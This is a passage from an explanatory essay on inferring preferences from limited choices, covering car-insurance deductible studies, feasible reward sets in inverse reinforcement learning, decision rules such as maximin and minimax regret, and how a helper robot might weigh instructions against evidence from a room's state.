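If every tenant had at least two places to choose from, nobody is using the one they like least. So the 20% who use the cellar don't rank it last, and at most 80% of tenants rank it last. By the same reasoning, at most 50% rank the hall last and at most 70% the balcony. But the visitor can't tell how many like the cellar best. It could be everybody, if the 80% who don't use it have no key.

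If every tenant had all three places, exactly 20% like the cellar best.

| Options each tenant had | Share who rank the cellar last | Share who like it best |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps only one | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| At least two | 0 to 80% | 0 to 100% |
| All three | 0 to 80% | 20% |

The visitor can also make a weaker assumption, for example that no more than 10% of tenants had only one place to choose from. Then at least 10% of tenants chose the cellar over somewhere else, so at most 90% rank it last.

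### Car insurance

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, applied this reasoning to 111,890 American households buying car insurance. Each household chose a *deductible* (the part of any claim it would pay itself) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A lower deductible costs more each year, so the choice is evidence of how much the household dislikes risk.

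Earlier studies generally assumed that every household had considered every deductible, and they tended to find an implausibly strong dislike of risk. Lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 cost about $65 a year on average. The average household had an 8.8% chance of a claim, so the extra cover would pay out only about $22 a year on average. A household that paid the $65 seems to dislike risk strongly if it had considered both options. But perhaps the sales agent never quoted the $500 deductible, or the household ruled it out because it didn't have $500 in savings. In that case, the earlier studies would have mistaken the household's limited options for a dislike of risk.

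Aguiar and Kashaev's method can infer people's options from repeated choices, but here there was only one choice per household. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households weigh costs by their probabilities and choose the best deductible they consider. They also assumed that each household had considered at least three of the five deductibles, but not which ones, and they allowed the options considered to depend on how the household felt about risk.

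They express the results as a *risk premium*, which is what a household would pay above the expected loss to avoid a risk. For a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the expected loss is $100, so the risk premium is what the household would pay above $100.

| Assumption about the options | Average risk premium |
|---|---|
| At least three of the five, in any pattern | $62 to $307 |
| Random sets, every deductible equally likely to be included | $115 to $117 |
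| Random sets, some deductibles likelier than others | $211 to $216 |

The last two rows are far more precise, but they contradict each other. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". The precision comes from detailed assumptions about how households end up with their options, and the data reject the model in the middle row.

The range in the top row means that a fairly mild dislike of risk can explain the choices, and that at least a quarter of households may hardly mind risk at all. It doesn't show that households actually dislike risk this little. An earlier study of Israeli drivers by Cohen and Einav gives a premium of $267, which is also inside the range.

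Barseghyan and colleagues then also assumed that the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its attitude to risk. Under this assumption, they found that at most 24% of households could have considered all five.

Part of the evidence for this is the popularity of the $200 deductible. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 lowers a household's premium, and raising it to $250 saves the same amount again while adding only $50 to what the household would pay after a claim. Anyone who thinks the first increase is worthwhile should therefore make the second. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. They may never have considered the $250 deductible.

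They may also have considered it and miscalculated. The model counts such a household as having restricted options, so "more than three in four" depends on the assumption that people choose well among the options they consider. Adding small random errors to households' choices hardly changed the range for the dislike of risk. With errors half as large as the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range widened to include the possibility that no household minded risk.

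### Sets of rewards in machine learning

AI researchers call the corresponding range a *feasible reward set*, the set of all rewards that fit what they have observed. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build one from the behaviour of several people who share a reward but pursue it imperfectly, perhaps because they lack skill or resources. The analyst specifies a limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best possible. The set contains only the rewards under which nobody exceeds their limit.

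Let v be the net value of cleaning to Bob, and suppose his allowance for lost value is 0.5 per weekend. He cleans on 11.9% of weekends. If v is positive, he loses an average of 0.881v per weekend by not cleaning every weekend, so v can't exceed 0.57. If v is negative, he loses an average of 0.119 times its size per weekend by cleaning at all, so v can't be below −4.2. Suppose a neighbour has the same v and the same allowance but cleans on 70% of weekends. Her behaviour is consistent with values from −0.71 to 1.67, so only values from −0.71 to 0.57 fit both people.

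Each new person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to what an observer would learn from a perfect demonstrator, even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect, as long as the people's behaviour covers enough of the possibilities. But the set always includes v = 0, because indifference fits every record.

The allowance lets the analyst account for limits without specifying them, but it has to be large enough. The Bob who likes a clean room by 2 and is seldom free falls short of someone who always has time by 0.881 × 2, or 1.76 per weekend. An allowance of only 0.5 would exclude the true answer, and adding more people couldn't correct the error.

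### Acting without a single answer

A helper can use a range without first deciding which value is true. Suppose a helper could clean the room for either of the two Bobs from the availability version, with no other downside for either. One likes a clean room by 2 and the other dislikes it by 2. If the two Bobs are equally likely, cleaning is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 on average. Once Bob has said he would like the room clean, the probability that he means it is 0.73, and cleaning is worth about 0.9 on average.

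These sums assume that a unit of reward means the same for both Bobs. The choice formula measures how much a person wants something relative to how random their choices are, so the two figures of 2 are comparable only if both Bobs choose equally reliably. If the Bob who likes a clean room were twice as reliable, the same behaviour would mean that he preferred it by only 1. Cleaning would then be worth −0.5 if the two Bobs were equally likely, and about 0.2 if the probability that Bob likes a clean room were 0.73. We can't tell from Bob's behaviour which units are right.

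Averaging over a large set of rewards is easier than it sounds. A plan's total reward adds up the rewards it collects, weighted by how often it collects them, so averaging over rewards gives the same result as using the average reward once:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[V^{\pi}_r\big] = V^{\pi}_{\bar r}$$

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose a plan for a new environment by calculating the centre of a feasible reward set and planning with it. The set is unbounded, so they first have to decide which part of it to average over.

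Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual choice, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, favours some behaviour before anyone has observed anything. For example, suppose one room offers one activity and the room next door offers two, and each activity's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The best activity is next door two times out of three. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every possible plan equally likely before any observation. This is reasonable when the analyst knows nothing else, but it is also a choice, and observation gives no reason to prefer it to the usual one.

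A cautious helper might prefer to guard against the worst case. In the cost version, suppose cleaning costs Bob at most 6, so w lies between −2 and 4. Three common rules then give three different answers:

| Rule | What the helper does |
|---|---|
| Best average, with every w equally likely | Cleans, because the average w is 1 |
| Best worst outcome (*maximin*) | Leaves the room alone, because cleaning could cost Bob 2 |
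| Smallest possible regret (*minimax regret*) | Cleans with probability 2/3 |

Under minimax regret, the last rule, a helper who cleans with probability δ has a regret of 4(1 − δ) if w is 4 and 2δ if w is −2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 2/3, so if many people were in Bob's position, the helper would clean two thirds of their rooms. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows that the three rules generally disagree in this way when the truth is only partially identified, and that minimax regret then divides people between the two treatments.

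Both cautious rules depend heavily on the ends of the range. If nobody sets an upper limit on the cost, w could be enormous, and so could the regret of leaving the room alone. Minimax regret then leads to always cleaning, while maximin still leads to never cleaning. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) adds that when both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, maximin typically permits every choice, and that minimax regret often has many solutions. Real visitors also have data from only a limited number of Mondays. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes recent extensions of minimax regret to cases where data are scarce as well as ambiguous.

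### What an answer is worth

Asking Bob first often beats all three rules. If the helper could learn for certain which of the two Bobs he was, it would clean only for the one who wants it. At even odds that is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0 for acting at once. In general, if p is the probability that Bob likes a clean room, a perfect answer adds

$$2 \times \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

It adds about 0.55 at a probability of 0.73, but only 0.1 at a probability of 0.95, because the helper would almost certainly have done the right thing anyway.

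Bob's real answers are not perfectly reliable. If the probabilities of his saying he would like the room clean are 0.8 and 0.3, as before, then at even odds his answer is worth 0.5. If embarrassment raises the second probability to 0.6, his answer is worth 0.2. Whether to ask depends on how much the question bothers him. It may not be worth waking him for a single cleaning, but if the helper will come every week for a year, asking once can improve fifty decisions.

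A helper can't ask about everything before it starts. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how they like their walls painted before baking a cake. The robot has to act while it is still unsure, and avoid ruling out things it may later learn people want.

### Trying something that can be undone

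One way to do this is to try a small part of the job. Suppose the helper tidies a tenth of Bob's room, remembers where everything was and watches how he reacts. If Bob is pleased, the helper tidies the rest. If not, it puts everything back, and Bob has lost 0.2. At even odds, the trial is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, nearly as much as a perfect answer. This relies on Bob's reaction being clear, and on his reaction to a tenth of the room matching how he would feel about the whole room.

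Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice when a step can't be undone. For each reward r that may be the true one, it compares what it could still achieve after doing nothing (∅) with what it could still achieve after the action a:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

The robot subtracts a multiple of this impact from the action's value when it decides what to do next. Stacking Bob's papers has an impact of 0, since he can spread them out again. If the robot threw them away, Bob might lose 6 if he needs them and nothing if he doesn't. When both cases are equally likely, the impact is 3, so a robot that expected to gain 1 from a clearer desk would stop. Some earlier methods penalise any plan that includes throwing the papers away. Here the robot can start the job and pause only when it reaches the papers,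 which is a good moment to ask.

The formula compares every action with doing nothing, so doing nothing always has an impact of 0. That score is too low if there is damp behind the pile of clothes, because waiting can also destroy things that people want.

### Two mistakes and their costs

A helper who leaves the mess alone may be preserving a hardship as if Bob wanted it. A helper who cleans may be "fixing" something that Bob chose. If neglecting the hardship costs him G and an unwanted cleaning costs him L, cleaning is better on average when

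$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If both losses are 2, the helper should clean whenever p is above 0.5. If L is 6 because cleaning might lose papers that Bob needs, p has to be above 0.75. Bob saying that he would like the room clean raises p only to 0.73, which is not quite enough.

How long a mistake lasts also matters. Bob will probably complain the day he finds his papers moved. But if the helper leaves a mess he wanted gone, nothing has happened for him to complain about, and the mistake may continue for months. If this second mistake lasts ten weeks, with a loss of 2 a week, while one complaint is enough to stop unwanted cleaning, the helper should clean whenever p is above 0.09.

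Many institutions instead favor the status quo. Manski describes how medical researchers often recommend keeping an existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that a new one is equally good on average. A helper who followed a similar rule, changing nothing without strong evidence, would rarely disturb what people had chosen but would leave many hardships in place.

Making an offer can avoid both mistakes. Bergman and colleagues' programme offered Seattle's voucher families help to move, which they were free to ignore. Treating the families' addresses as their preference would have left them without that help, while moving them without asking would have uprooted some who wanted to stay near relatives. Offers still miss people who can't accept, such as a parent with no time to meet the staff, so a refusal is better evidence of what someone wants when accepting would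 have been easy.

### When an instruction conflicts with the room

Suppose Bob tells his robot to clean up, but the robot has inferred from his room that he likes the mess. Shah and colleagues expected conflicts like this with RLSP. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, but people normally give a robot instructions because they want something to change.

Their robot adds the two rewards together:

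$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{inferred}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{specified}}$$

The designer has to choose λ, the weight on the instruction, and a single value may not work for everything in the room. Suppose the inferred reward is −2 for a clean room and −1.5 for a broken vase, while the instruction gives 1 for a clean room and 1 for each minute saved. The robot cleans only if λ is above 2. But if knocking over the vase would save a minute, the robot breaks it whenever λ is above 1.5, so no value of λ makes it both clean the room and spare the vase.

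Shah and colleagues also tried treating the instruction as a first guess about what Alice wants and updating it with the state of the room. This performed about as well as adding, though there was some evidence that adding was slightly more robust. They point out that the instruction is a strange first guess. Alice has already arranged the room to suit herself, so her instruction will predictably differ from what she was aiming at before.

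They suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task somebody was doing and the background rules they were following, such as not breaking vases. The robot would keep the rules and replace the task with the instructions it is given. For Bob, that would remove the −2 for a clean room, and any λ between 0 and 1.5 would work. Looking for what people with different goals have in common might reveal the rules, but if everyone in a flat works double shifts, the mess might look like a rule they all follow.

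Instructions can also be mistaken. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their robot plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations, such as on a new kind of terrain.

When words and behaviour conflict, multiplying their probabilities together as if both were reliable can be dangerous. Suppose Bob's words suggest that w is 2 and his room suggests that it is −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a w of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The robot is now more confident than either source alone would make it, but in a value that both sources make very unlikely.

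Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when two sources of evidence about what a person wants conflict, at least one must be confidently wrong, so the robot should become less certain. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The assistant should keep all four open, including the middle two, which neither source favors, and check with her before booking. Perhaps Alice used to be short of money and now isn't, in which case her past bookings reflect her old budget rather than what she wants today.

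Their own algorithm looks for rewards that fit behaviour between what the two sources recommend. In a small simulated world, it balanced caution and usefulness well. When the sources agree, it mostly follows them. That lets the robot do its job, but gives no protection when both sources are wrong in the same way. For example, Bob might have grown used to the mess and say he doesn't mind it.

Rohin Shah, one of RLSP's designers, advises against giving a robot the inferred reward as its whole objective. One reason he gives is that a system without a good model of people's mistakes can't do better than the people it learned from, so it should mostly leave things as they are. The same applies to a system without a good model of people's limits. It would keep Bob's room as messy as his double shifts have made it. Shah wants to use the state of the world instead to prevent some bad outcomes and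 to learn more about what people want without giving them extra work. For example, a robot could reasonably walk around a vase because it is still unbroken, and ask Bob about the mess.
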